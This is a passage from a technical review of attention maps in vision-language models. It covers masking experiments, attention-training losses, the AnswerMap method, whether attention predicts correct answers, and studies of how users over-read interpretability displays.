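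For newer models, the best evidence comes from masking. Park and colleagues used RefCOCO to choose the heads, then masked them while the models answered other kinds of questions. The table gives the range of accuracy changes across four models, in percentage points.

| Questions about | Benchmark | Top 20 heads masked | 20 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes such as colour | VAW | −25.5 to −18.2 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
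| Sizes of objects | SpatialRGPT | −27.9 to −9.4 | −4.6 to +3.4 |
| Spatial reasoning | CV-Bench | −21.8 to −11.7 | −3.2 to +2.5 |
| Counts | CountBenchQA | −22.4 to −12.8 | +0.2 to +1.2 |

The heads clearly matter for tasks other than the one used to identify them, probably because a model has to find a banner before it can report the banner's colour. But the models still answered 60% to 75% of the counting questions correctly without these heads, so they must get much of what they need for counting from elsewhere. The results also don't show that words like "red", "behind" or "three" have maps of their own.

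Researchers know least about what these heads do when the named object is not in the picture. The grounding tests only use descriptions of objects that are present, and Kang and colleagues' procedure draws a box even when the object is missing. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, a model correctly answered that a purple jet was visible, then denied it after the heads were masked. This suggests that masking the heads can make a model miss an object that is present, but it doesn't show how they respond to a missing one.

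That would be easy to test with pairs of photographs that differ only in whether they contain a knife. If the heads put much less total weight on the image when there is no knife, a display could warn the user. But Cao and colleagues' classifier performed near chance, which is a reason to doubt that one threshold would work for every picture.

### Training attention towards the right region

If a model's attention misses the relevant region, one remedy is to train the attention directly. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, added a second term to the usual training loss:

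$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{answer}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}D_{KL}\left(P\,\|\,Q^{(l)}\right)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{answer}}$ is lower when the model predicts the correct answer. $Q^{(l)}$ is the attention of the answer's last token over the image in layer $l$, averaged over the heads and scaled to sum to 1. $P$ is a target map with most of its weight on the relevant patches, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\lambda$ was 1. The second term shrinks as the model's attention approaches the target.

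The researchers compared this with ordinary training on the same questions. The tasks were to count the intersections of two lines, decide whether a line connects two points, give the position of a red square in a grid, and point to an object in a photograph.

| Model and task | Before training | Answers only | Answers and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, intersections | 27.9% | 49.1% | 55.7% |
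| LLaVA-1.5-7B, connected points | 50.0% | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, red square | 10.4% | 20.4% | 40.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, pointing | 5.8% | 9.5% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, intersections | 47.6% | 62.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, connected points | 49.6% | 53.8% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, red square | 6.1% | 28.6% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, pointing | 16.8% | 26.3% | 35.8% |

Answers improved in all eight cases. On RefCOCO's validation set, where Qwen2.5-VL was already 90.1% accurate, ordinary training raised accuracy to 90.7%, and adding the attention term raised it to 91.5%. The large gains therefore come from tasks the models did badly on, three of which use artificial drawings. Some tests also seem small. The red-square scores look like fractions of 49 images, so Qwen2.5-VL's gain there would be the difference between 14 and 22 correct answers.

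For the intersections, the target map marks where the lines cross, while the answer is only a number. The attention term therefore gives the model extra information, and the gain could come from that information rather than from better attention. The red square doesn't have this problem, because its position is both the answer and the target. There, the same information helped more when training also applied it to the attention weights. Training towards deliberately wrong patches would be a useful further control.

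Training only the heads that already locate objects isn't necessarily the best way to improve a model. On the intersection task, training only the five most promising heads gave Qwen2.5-VL 64.8%, while training the average of all heads in every layer gave 70.2%. Training only layers 13 to 16 gave 63.0%, barely more than ordinary training.

Park and colleagues tried a gentler method that doesn't specify where attention should go. They trained models to prefer their normal answers over the ones produced with the top 20 heads masked, which raised accuracy on the RefCOCO datasets by an average of 0.78 points.

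A model trained with Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's loss attends to the right region partly because the loss directly rewards it for doing so. When the display shows attention on the right region, this is therefore weaker evidence that the answer depends on that region than it would be for a model whose attention was not trained directly.

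## What attention on an object says about the answer

Suppose a user asks whether there is a knife on the table, and the map for "knife" is bright exactly where the knife lies. The user might conclude that the answer depends on that part of the picture, or that the answer is probably right. Either conclusion can be true without the other, because a model can use the right patches and still mistake the knife for a spoon, or answer correctly just because most tables in its training data had knives on them.

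Changing the highlighted region or the attention weights tests whether the answer depends on them. Testing whether well-placed attention signals a correct answer requires comparing the maps for many right and wrong answers.

### Changing the weights

An early dispute over whether a model's predictions depend on its attention weights concerned text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the weights can be one valid explanation without being the only one, and that whether they count as an explanation depends on how the term is defined. They also argued that a fair test must account for the whole model.

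Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on VLMs in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, replacing part of the attention scores in chosen layers with random noise. With noise in layers 1 to 27 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 87.5% on POPE and fell from 63.3% to 62.9% on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. LLaVA-1.5-7B did about as well as before, or slightly better, with noise in layers 18 to 23.

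This seems to contradict Park and colleagues, who found that masking only 20 heads left Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost unable to locate objects. But a head with noisy weights probably still passes on a rough average of the image tokens, while a masked head passes on nothing. Writing exact coordinates also takes more precise information than answering most benchmark questions. So the details of a map may matter a lot for one task and very little for another, even in the same model.

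### Masking the highlighted region

Users of an attention display usually care less about the weights than about what the bright patches show. The obvious way to test whether the answer depends on those patches is to mask them and see whether the answer changes.

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, masked the 30% of patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 11.3 points in PaliGemma-3B. They take this as proof that attention is causally necessary, but they report no comparison with masking random patches. For LLaVA, 30% of the image is about 173 patches, and masking that many would probably lower accuracy somewhat wherever they were.

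A second test includes this control. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) adds a separate module, called a visual grounder, to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The model first writes what to check in the image. Guided by that statement, the grounder attends to the image and passes 32 vectors back to the model, which continues its reasoning. The researchers masked the regions the grounder attended to most and measured accuracy on V*, the benchmark of small details in crowded scenes.

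| Masked regions | Accuracy on V* | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | – |
| Random | 77.7% | −6.1 |
| Most attended by the grounder | 36.5% | −47.3 |

The questions are multiple choice, and 36.5% is about what guessing would score. The grounder's attention clearly finds the regions that matter.

Attention in an ordinary VLM may not do the same. During training, Zhu and colleagues rewarded the grounder when its attention resembled a map from another model, SigLIP, and the answer was correct, so their result partly tests SigLIP's map.

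More generally, masking can show that an answer depends on a region, but not that the information reached the answer through the highlighted head. The attention map only determines where the mask goes. Most V* questions become unanswerable once the object they ask about is gone, so a person who outlined that object by hand, without looking at any attention weights, would probably cause a similar drop in accuracy. Testing whether the information passed through the head requires changing that head.

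For a single answer, a user can measure how much its probability changes instead of checking whether the answer itself changes. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) describes a method that finds the layer where attention over the image changes most from the layer before, takes the attention map from just before that change, and paints grey the image regions that are brightest on the map. It then recomputes the probability of the same answer word. If "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.60, those regions mattered, even though the model would still answer yes.

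### A map made from yes-or-no questions

*AnswerMap* (2026) describes a way to make a heatmap without any attention weights. It cuts the image into horizontal and vertical bands, shows the model each band alone, and asks whether the object is in it. The map combines the probabilities of "yes" for each row $i$ and column $j$:

$$M_{ij}=p_i^{\mathrm{row}}\,p_j^{\mathrm{col}}$$

Suppose there are three rows and three columns, and the knife is at the bottom left. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the bottom row, 0.8 for the left column, and at most 0.3 for each of the other rows and columns. The bottom-left cell gets 0.72, and no other cell gets more than 0.27.

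The method takes 16 questions to produce an 8×8 map, while masking the 64 cells one at a time takes 65 runs, including one with the full image. It needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so it also works on closed models, and its developers ran it on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol.

The multiplication can highlight cells that don't contain the object. If one knife is at the bottom left and another is at the top right, the top-left and bottom-right cells also light up, because their rows and columns each contain a knife.

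The developers compared their maps with others on Qwen3-VL-4B. They took questions that the model had answered correctly, painted over the eight of 64 image cells that were brightest on each map, and counted how often the answer changed. TextVQA is a dataset of questions about text in photographs.

| Map used to choose the region | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
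| One cell masked at a time | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Relevancy map | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Token Activation Map | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Raw attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Raw attention, last layer | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Random region | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On TextVQA, the regions with the most raw attention affected the answer more than random regions did, but the answer still stayed the same without them in about four cases out of five. On GQA, they affected the answer no more than random regions did. Relevancy maps of the kind LVLM-Interpret draws were much better at identifying the regions that mattered on both datasets.

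In a second test, the developers asked the model to point at a described object and checked how highly each map ranked that point. A random map would score 0.5. AnswerMap scored 0.82 with an 8×8 grid and 0.85 with two coarser grids combined, while attention in the best layer scored 0.38. This test favours AnswerMap because AnswerMap's questions about the bands, like the request to point, ask the model where the object is.

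The attention maps in these tests were also a poor example of what attention can show. They still contained sinks, which were brighter than the object in this model's maps when Zhang, Martin and colleagues examined them. A fairer comparison would use a map without sinks, or one from the few heads that locate objects. These tests are good evidence against raw layer maps, which many displays show first.

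AnswerMap's lead over masking one cell at a time is also less robust than the table suggests. In three other models, its regions changed the answer at most 0.8 percentage points more often, and its larger advantage was speed.

At least one test favours raw attention. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) reports that a deletion test supports its maps, which sum attention over all heads and layers for questions about charts. Results may also vary between pictures. According to *AnswerMap*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that often no single attended region was necessary for the answer. If a sign appears twice in a photograph, for example, masking one copy leaves the answer unchanged even if the model had used it.

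AnswerMap's developers also examined wrong answers that depend on the image. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-4B said "yes" 4,006 times, and in 223 of those cases the object wasn't there. Painting over the map's region changed 69.5% of these false answers, compared with 11.2% for a random region. For the correct "yes" answers, the figures were 41.0% and 1.4%. The false answers were often caused by something in the picture, so showing that an answer depends on a region is not evidence that the answer is right.

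### The shape of attention and correct answers

Mann and colleagues tested a version of the second claim on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Many people assume that a sharply focused map means the answer is trustworthy and a scattered map means the model is uncertain. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, reports the same models, samples and main figures, so the two papers count as one study.

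For each layer, the researchers averaged attention over all heads and over the words of the answer, and scaled the weights on the image to sum to 1. They described the resulting map with two numbers. The first is the entropy of the weights over individual patches, which rises as attention spreads out. It is 0 if all the attention is on one patch and 3.0 if 20 patches share it equally. The second is the number of separate groups of touching patches in the brightest part of the map, minus one, so a map with a single focus scores 0.

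The pooled data contained 3,090 samples: 1,000 questions from POPE, 90 open-ended prompts, 1,000 counting questions and 1,000 questions about spatial relations. The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of clusters (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024), so even a weak overall relationship is unlikely.

But neither number measures where the attention is. A map focused on blank wall gets the same scores as one focused just as sharply on the knife. The study is strong evidence that sharp focus doesn't indicate a correct answer, but it doesn't test whether attention on the right object does.

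The cluster count is also a strange measure for most of these questions, because a question about whether a cup is left of a plate involves two objects, and a counting question may involve many. In one of the researchers' examples, the picture showed three baseball players and attention correctly formed three clusters, but LLaVA answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92.

This objection doesn't apply to POPE, where each question names one object, but the shape of attention was useless there too. The table shows how well several signals separated right answers from wrong ones on POPE. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

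| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Attention sinks may explain much of the first row. In LLaVA, Mann and colleagues saw attention sharpen abruptly in the second layer and then change little until the end. They interpret this as the model fixing on visual features early. But Kang and colleagues saw LLaVA's sinks appear in the same layer. If a few sinks dominate the average over heads, the entropy mostly measures the sinks, which depend little on the question.

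One of the researchers' own examples supports the same conclusion. They asked PaliGemma "Is the dog wearing a collar?" and it wrongly answered no. They describe its attention as sharply focused on the dog, with an entropy of 0.321. Attention split evenly over just 1.4 patches would have about that entropy, and a dog normally covers many more patches, so the map may have had one very bright patch that happened to lie on the dog.

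More detailed information about the maps helped somewhat. A classifier trained on LLaVA's complete attention maps from all 32 layers scored 0.725. It could use the position of the attention as well as its shape, but it was not given the location of the relevant object.

The classifiers on hidden states did much better, but their scores should be treated with some caution. If the researchers tested on a fifth of the 1,000 POPE questions, as they describe, Qwen2-VL's score depends on only about 25 wrong answers. Across four benchmarks, the classifier beat the answer's probability in 7 of 12 comparisons. For each of the three models, the second paper also lists identical scores for POPE and the open-ended prompts, which looks like a copying error.

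Agreement among answers is the most practical of these signals because it requires no access to the model's internals. The researchers asked each question ten times with some randomness and recorded the share of answers that matched the most common one. When all ten agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time. However, this method requires ten runs per question instead of one.

Mann and colleagues also examined where the model's answer forms by measuring, at each layer, how far the correct word was ahead of its strongest competitor. Feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention has moved information between tokens, accounted for 48% to 82% of the growth in this lead at its key stage. So even when attention brings in the right information, a later step can still turn it into the wrong word.

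Their experiments on individual neurons provide less evidence. Switching off five neurons in LLaVA lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5% on 200 questions, a difference of four answers. Zeroing about half of one layer's neurons barely affected PaliGemma or Qwen2-VL.

### Attention on the evidence for a wrong answer

To check whether attention is on the right object, researchers need images in which people have marked the evidence. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used such images from the VisualCoT dataset. They found that the deeper layers put more attention on the marked evidence than on the rest of the image, whether the answer was right or wrong. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention was most clearly on the evidence in roughly layers 16 to 26.

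They also measured how well attention ranks the patches. In the next table, a score of 0.5 means that evidence patches rank no higher than others. The selected layers are the best tenth of each model's layers, which the researchers chose using about 100 annotated examples.

| Model | First half of layers | Second half | Selected layers, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.594 | 0.795 | 0.852 |
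| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.513 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.565 | 0.659 | 0.800 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.554 | 0.681 | 0.812 |

These scores cover right and wrong answers together. To compare the two, Liu, Chen and colleagues plot attention on the evidence in each layer. The curves show that a wrong answer can accompany well-placed attention, so such attention does not guarantee a correct answer. It could still be more common when the answer is right.

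The researchers then tried to make the model use the evidence. They took attention from the selected layers and replaced isolated bright patches with the average of their neighbours, which should remove many sinks. After smoothing the map, they darkened the rest of the picture:

$$\hat I=\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12 e\right)I$$

Here $I$ is the original brightness of a pixel and $e$ is its value on the map, from 0 to 1. A pixel with a value of 1 keeps its original brightness, while a pixel with a value of 0 loses half. The model then answers the question again using the altered picture.

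| Model | Original picture | Evidence highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.6% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3% | 75.3% |

The average gain across eight models was 5.67 points. For LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5, however, the researchers used Qwen2.5-VL's attention to choose what to highlight, so the largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, isn't evidence that this model had found the right region itself. The four models in the table used their own attention and gained 5.5 points on average, so the main result holds. Simply instructing a model to pay attention to the visual evidence changed its accuracy by less than a point.

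Highlighting removed a net 11% to 21% of the errors in these four models, which gives a rough limit on how many mistakes this method can repair. In the remaining errors, the model may have attended to the wrong region, misread the text there, or failed at a later step. All the questions were about localised information, such as a line on a receipt, so the share could differ for questions about objects or whole scenes.

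A useful control would be to highlight random regions, and AnswerMap's developers ran a similar one. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B a second image, cropped to the region their map had marked, and this corrected 21 of its 42 wrong answers on TextVQA. But a random crop corrected 16. The marked crop also made about 17 right answers wrong, so overall accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.4%. A corrected answer after a change to the picture is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the model had overlooked the region.

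Other researchers have also found that a model can attend to the right region and still answer wrongly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to count the legs of three-legged animals, its final layer attended to the legs but the model gave wrong answers, probably because it relied on what those animals normally look like. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes two kinds of failure in tasks about differences between pictures. Sometimes attention misses the difference, and sometimes it lands on the right region but the text describes the wrong attribute.

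Spatial questions add a step between finding the objects and answering. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, information about the objects' positions appears before the model determines how they relate. The models needed only rough positions. An attention map can therefore be useful without matching an object's outline, but even a map that perfectly matches both a cup and a plate doesn't show whether the model has determined which is on the left.

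### Total attention and hallucination

In the cricket bat question from Cao, Zou and colleagues, total attention on the image peaked in the layer that produced the wrong answer. This is a counterexample to another common idea, that models hallucinate when they put too little attention on the image. The researchers also looked at a larger set of hallucinated answers from MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, and read off the answer each layer would have given.

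The layer with the most attention on the image would have given the correct answer in only 7.7% of these cases, so attention to the image often peaked when the model already favoured the wrong answer. But the researchers selected these cases because the final answer was wrong, and many late layers will give that same answer. Without the same figure for cases the model answered correctly, the 7.7% doesn't show that high attention predicts a wrong answer.

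They propose a different measure, which compares each patch with its neighbours and is high when attention changes sharply between them. The layer with the lowest value would have given the correct answer in 43% of the hallucinated cases. This is much better than 7.7%, but a coin toss would correctly answer half of all yes-or-no questions. A single bright sink would also raise the measure, even if it had nothing to do with the mistake.

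Too little attention may still cause some hallucinations. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute them partly to insufficient visual attention and partly to an imbalance among heads. In their hallucinated samples, heads that fail to pick up visual information were unusually active. Adding up attention over all heads would hide this, because the total counts a head that finds the object the same as one that attends to a sink.

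### Reading a well-placed, misplaced or diffuse map

The findings of these studies conflict less than their titles imply, because the studies measure different properties of attention. The sharpness and total amount of attention have little proven value as signs of a correct answer. Where attention falls is more informative, but nobody has yet properly measured how much more.

Measuring how attention on an object relates to the answer would need the model's accuracy and how often its attention is on the right object, counted separately for correct and wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and its attention is on the right object for 90% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones.

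| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on the object | 72 | 14 | 84% |
| Attention elsewhere | 8 | 6 | 57% |

A well-placed map raises the chance of a correct answer only from 80% to 84%, because most wrong answers also have well-placed maps. A misplaced map changes the chance much more, lowering it to 57%, but the answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. With other percentages, these effects could be much larger or disappear.

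Mann and colleagues judged attention to be tightly focused on the relevant object in about 15% of 100 mistakes LLaVA made on POPE. They don't give the same figure for correct answers. Many POPE questions ask about objects that aren't in the picture, and for these there is no right place for attention to be.

Xi and colleagues compared attention between image patches for right and wrong answers. The regions relevant to the question had 13.1% of the strong links when the answer was correct and 4.2% when it was wrong. This suggests that the location of attention matters, but a user who selects a word in a display sees the weights between that word and the image regions, which this study did not compare.

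If a map is well placed and its bright area moves when the user selects another word, the user can infer that the selected head distinguishes the object from its surroundings. Such a map also makes it less likely that a mistake came from the model failing to find the object. It doesn't show whether the model recognised the object's colour, read its label correctly or worked out its position relative to something else. For the answer about the knife, asking the question ten times would be a better check than looking at the map.

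The most common explanations for a **misplaced** map are the least interesting. The bright patch may be a sink, or the user may be looking at an early layer or at a head that has nothing to do with objects. If the patch changes with the word and appears in several middle layers, the next step is to mask it, and then separately mask a region of the same size elsewhere. If only the first mask changes the answer, the model used something outside the object, which could be a distraction or useful context, such as a hand that shows how someone is holding the knife.

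A **diffuse** map is the least informative. Some questions, such as whether it is raining, depend on the whole picture, and Mann and colleagues found scattered attention for about 22% of the correct answers they examined. The map may also look diffuse because the display averages a few focused heads with many unfocused ones. To find out whether the answer depends on the knife, a user can instead paint over the knife and check whether the answer changes.

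## How users come to see associations that are not there

A user who finds only a diffuse map for "knife" in one attention head can keep opening others. The small LXMERT in VisQA has 20 text-to-image heads, and LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads in its 32 layers. Some of their maps will be bright on the knife by chance.

### Searching through many heads

Suppose each of 20 heads puts its largest weight on one of 36 objects at random, and one of the objects is the knife. A single head misses the knife with a probability of 35/36, so the probability that at least one head hits it is

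$$1-\left(\frac{35}{36}\right)^{20}\approx 0.43$$

If the knife covers 5% of the image (29 of LLaVA's 576 patches) and each of the model's 1,024 heads has its brightest patch in a random place, about 51 heads (0.05 × 1,024) would, on average, have their brightest patch on the knife.

The 43% figure applies if the heads are independent. If all 20 heads always peaked on the same object, the probability would be 1/36, or about 3%. The average is 51 matches whether or not the heads are independent, as long as each has a 5% chance of matching. But if the heads tend to match on the same pictures, one picture might have several hundred matches and the next none.

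Many real heads tend to peak on whatever stands out in a picture rather than at random, and users tend to ask about the same things. If each of the 20 heads had a 20% chance of peaking on the knife because it was the most striking object, there would be a 99% chance that at least one did, even if none responded to the word.

Testing the same head on more pictures rules out most matches that occur by chance. If attention peaked at random, an average of about 2.6 of the 1,024 heads would hit the named object in both of two pictures, and 0.13 would hit it in all of three. More pictures help much less in ruling out a head that always peaks in the same place. If half of all named objects lie in the middle of the picture, a head that always peaks there will hit the named object in three pictures in a row one time in eight.

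A calculated chance level is therefore usually too low, and researchers need to measure how often a head appears to match when there is no association to find. Three comparisons do this in different ways:

| Comparison | Example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched word | The map for "cup", scored against the outline of the knife | Sinks and striking objects that are bright for any word |
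| Mismatched image | The map for "knife", scored against the outline of a knife in another photograph | A preference for the centre or another fixed position |
| Untrained model | The map for "knife" from a model with random weights | Patterns that come from the architecture or the input format |

Suppose 140 heads peak on the knife when the user selects "knife", and 120 peak there when the user selects "cup". The difference is only 20 heads, but a user who never selected "cup" would count all 140. Comparison with an untrained model can also cast doubt on an apparent association. Cao, Gan and colleagues' classifier for types of object scored higher on an untrained LXMERT than on the trained one.

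### Testing a region the model has selected

Even a single map involves a search, because the attention weights pick out a few patches from hundreds. *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) presents a significance test that accounts for this search in transformers that take only images. It tests whether the average brightness of the pixels whose attention is above a threshold differs from that of the rest.

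An ordinary test can give the wrong answer here because the model has already used pixel brightness to choose the region. For a brain scan without a tumour, the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.000, normally very strong evidence of a real difference, while the corrected test gave 0.801. For a scan with a tumour, both gave 0.000.

The correction compares the observed difference only with cases in which the model would have selected the same region:

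$$p=P\big(|Z|>|z_{\mathrm{obs}}|\;\big|\;Z\in\mathcal{Z}\big)$$

Here $z_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the observed difference in brightness, in standard deviations. $Z$ is the difference expected from noise, which follows a normal distribution, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of values for which the model would select this region.

Suppose the model selects a region only when the difference is above 3, and the observed difference is 3.2. The ordinary p-value of 0.0014 makes this difference look remarkable, but only because it ignores the selection. Among values above 3, about half are also above 3.2, so the corrected p-value is 0.51.

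On images of pure noise, the ordinary test and a permutation test both raised too many false alarms, while the corrected test kept the rate at the intended 5%. A significant result on the corrected test means only that the selected region really differs in brightness from its surroundings, not that the model's diagnosis depends on that region. The method doesn't involve words, but the same principle applies to attention displays. Any estimate of what chance would produce has to include the step that selected the map.

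### What people report seeing

There is good evidence that people report patterns in noise when they explore data. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) gave people synthetic datasets, so the researchers knew which relationships were real. Over 60% of the insights participants reported were false. The researchers had asked for "any reliable observations", according to Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) in *Odds and Insights*, so they weren't inviting wild guesses.

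The rate of false discoveries depends on the task and on how many real relationships a dataset contains. Sarma and colleagues cite another study in which people answered specific questions and got only about 20% wrong. In their own experiment, participants earned money for good decisions across many comparisons. Some ways of displaying uncertainty reduced false discoveries, but participants still made more than a statistically ideal decision-maker would.

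These participants looked at charts of ordinary data. Attention displays may be more likely to mislead, because the user already knows where the knife is before opening the first map, while someone browsing a table of sales figures has no such target. But fewer patterns can mislead a user who looks only for the knife.

People also explain away oddities that a tool shows them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists each use one of two popular tools that chart how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built six common problems into the task, such as duplicate categories and badly filled gaps in the data.

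On average, participants found 2.5 of the six planted problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. For one problem, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the chart at that age. One participant noticed the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. This made them less confident in the model, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable. They were also no more likely to voice suspicion, and about as willing to put the model into use. For any given chart, at most 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant. People with more experience of machine learning were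 more cautious.

These tools didn't show attention, and the survey participants couldn't explore the data themselves. The results still matter for attention displays because an attention weight is at least as easy to misread as a labelled bar in a chart. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several more studies in which people misused or over-trusted interpretability tools.

How a display looks can also change what people check. *IKIWISI* is a tool that shows a VLM's predictions, rather than its attention, as a grid of green and red cells. In the user study reported in *IKIWISI* (2025), rows of a single colour gave participants a good impression of the model, and they often didn't check the cells in those rows carefully. An isolated cell of the other colour drew every participant's attention. A bright patch in an attention map probably draws viewers' attention in the same way, whether it is evidence or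 a sink.

Language models can make the same mistake when they interpret attention heads. In an experiment in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), GPT-4o looked for patterns in what the heads of text models do, and five graduate students checked its descriptions. GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases. In 87% of its failures, it described a pattern that the students couldn't see.

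### Attention maps beside a model's answers

In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test of how attention maps affect people's judgement of a VQA model. Participants saw a picture and a question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly, earning a bonus for accuracy. They were right in 57.2% of 3,300 predictions without attention maps and 56.9% of 3,000 predictions with them.

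Participants were more likely to expect a correct answer from the model when the attention map highlighted the relevant region. This didn't help them, because the maps highlighted that region about equally well for right and wrong answers. In one example, the map highlighted a dump truck, but the model called it a pickup.

The model was a small four-layer transformer, and each map averaged all the heads in the last layer. A better choice of head might have helped. But the result agrees with the earlier study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues. Liu, Chen and colleagues have since found that newer VLMs also attend to the right evidence when they answer wrongly. Mann and colleagues advise against showing users the sharpness of attention as a sign of trustworthiness.

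There seems to be no study from 2024 to 2026 that shows people raw attention maps beside a current VLM's answers and measures whether their judgements improve. The encouraging result for document questions, from *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, concerns a model designed to mark its evidence. Participants in that study also said they would double-check an answer even when the evidence looked strong, but people may not do what they intend, as Kaur and colleagues' confident participants illustrate.

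### Maps that look right

An attention map can look plausible to a person without being faithful to the model. As a practical criterion, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats an explanation as faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model.

Researchers measure plausibility by comparing a model's maps with regions that people have marked. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) describes VQA-HAT, the best-known collection of such regions for visual question answering (VQA). Participants received a blurred image and a question, and removed only as much of the blur as they needed to answer. The resulting maps cover about 60,000 question-image pairs and contain some noise, because people also uncover regions that turn out to be irrelevant.

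The VQA-HAT paper compared human and model maps by rank correlation on a 14×14 grid, much as VL-InterpreT compares heatmaps with outlines. The VQA models of the time didn't seem to attend to the same regions as people, although more accurate models came closer. Despite that trend, agreement with people doesn't test whether a map is faithful to the model. If a model answers "yellow" to a question about a banana without using the photograph, a map that highlights the banana would be plausible but wrong.

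Ray and colleagues used these human maps to score several kinds of model map. They computed the rank correlation separately for right and wrong answers, then used a z-test to measure how clearly the two groups differed. A high z-score means a person could, in principle, use the map's agreement with human attention to tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Map | Correlation with human map, right answers | Correlation with human map, wrong answers | z-score |
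|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last layer's heads | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| Best single head | 0.35 | 0.31 | 3.87 |
| Map trained to imitate people | 0.57 | 0.54 | 2.56 |

(Another table in the paper swaps the last two z-scores, but the text supports the order given here.)

The third map comes from an extra module trained to predict where people would look. It looks by far the most plausible, and almost as plausible when the VQA model's answer is wrong. Because the module was trained to match human attention, the map's resemblance to human attention is poor evidence of how the VQA model reached its answer.

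The researchers chose the best single head on separate data, so its high z-score isn't just a result of searching across heads. But with 3,120 pairs of questions and images, even a small difference is statistically clear. The difference between 0.35 and 0.31 would be hard to see in any one picture.

Ray and colleagues also tried a blurred spot in the centre of every picture. The spot contains no information about the model, yet it scored 2.35, far above the 0.4 for averaged attention. They explain that VQA models tend to be right when the relevant object is in the middle. To support a claim that a map helps people, the map should therefore outscore the spot as well as a blank picture.

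Ray and colleagues' remedy is an error map, which marks regions that a second network associates with mistakes. They describe the improvement in people's predictions of whether the model would succeed as 30%, but accuracy rose from 57.2% without explanations to about 60% with attention and error maps together. With one of the two combinations of these maps, people got better at predicting failures (from 49.3% to 60.4%) but worse at predicting successes (from 64.0% to 59.5%), so much of the effect came from people expecting failure more often. The other combination slightly improved both.

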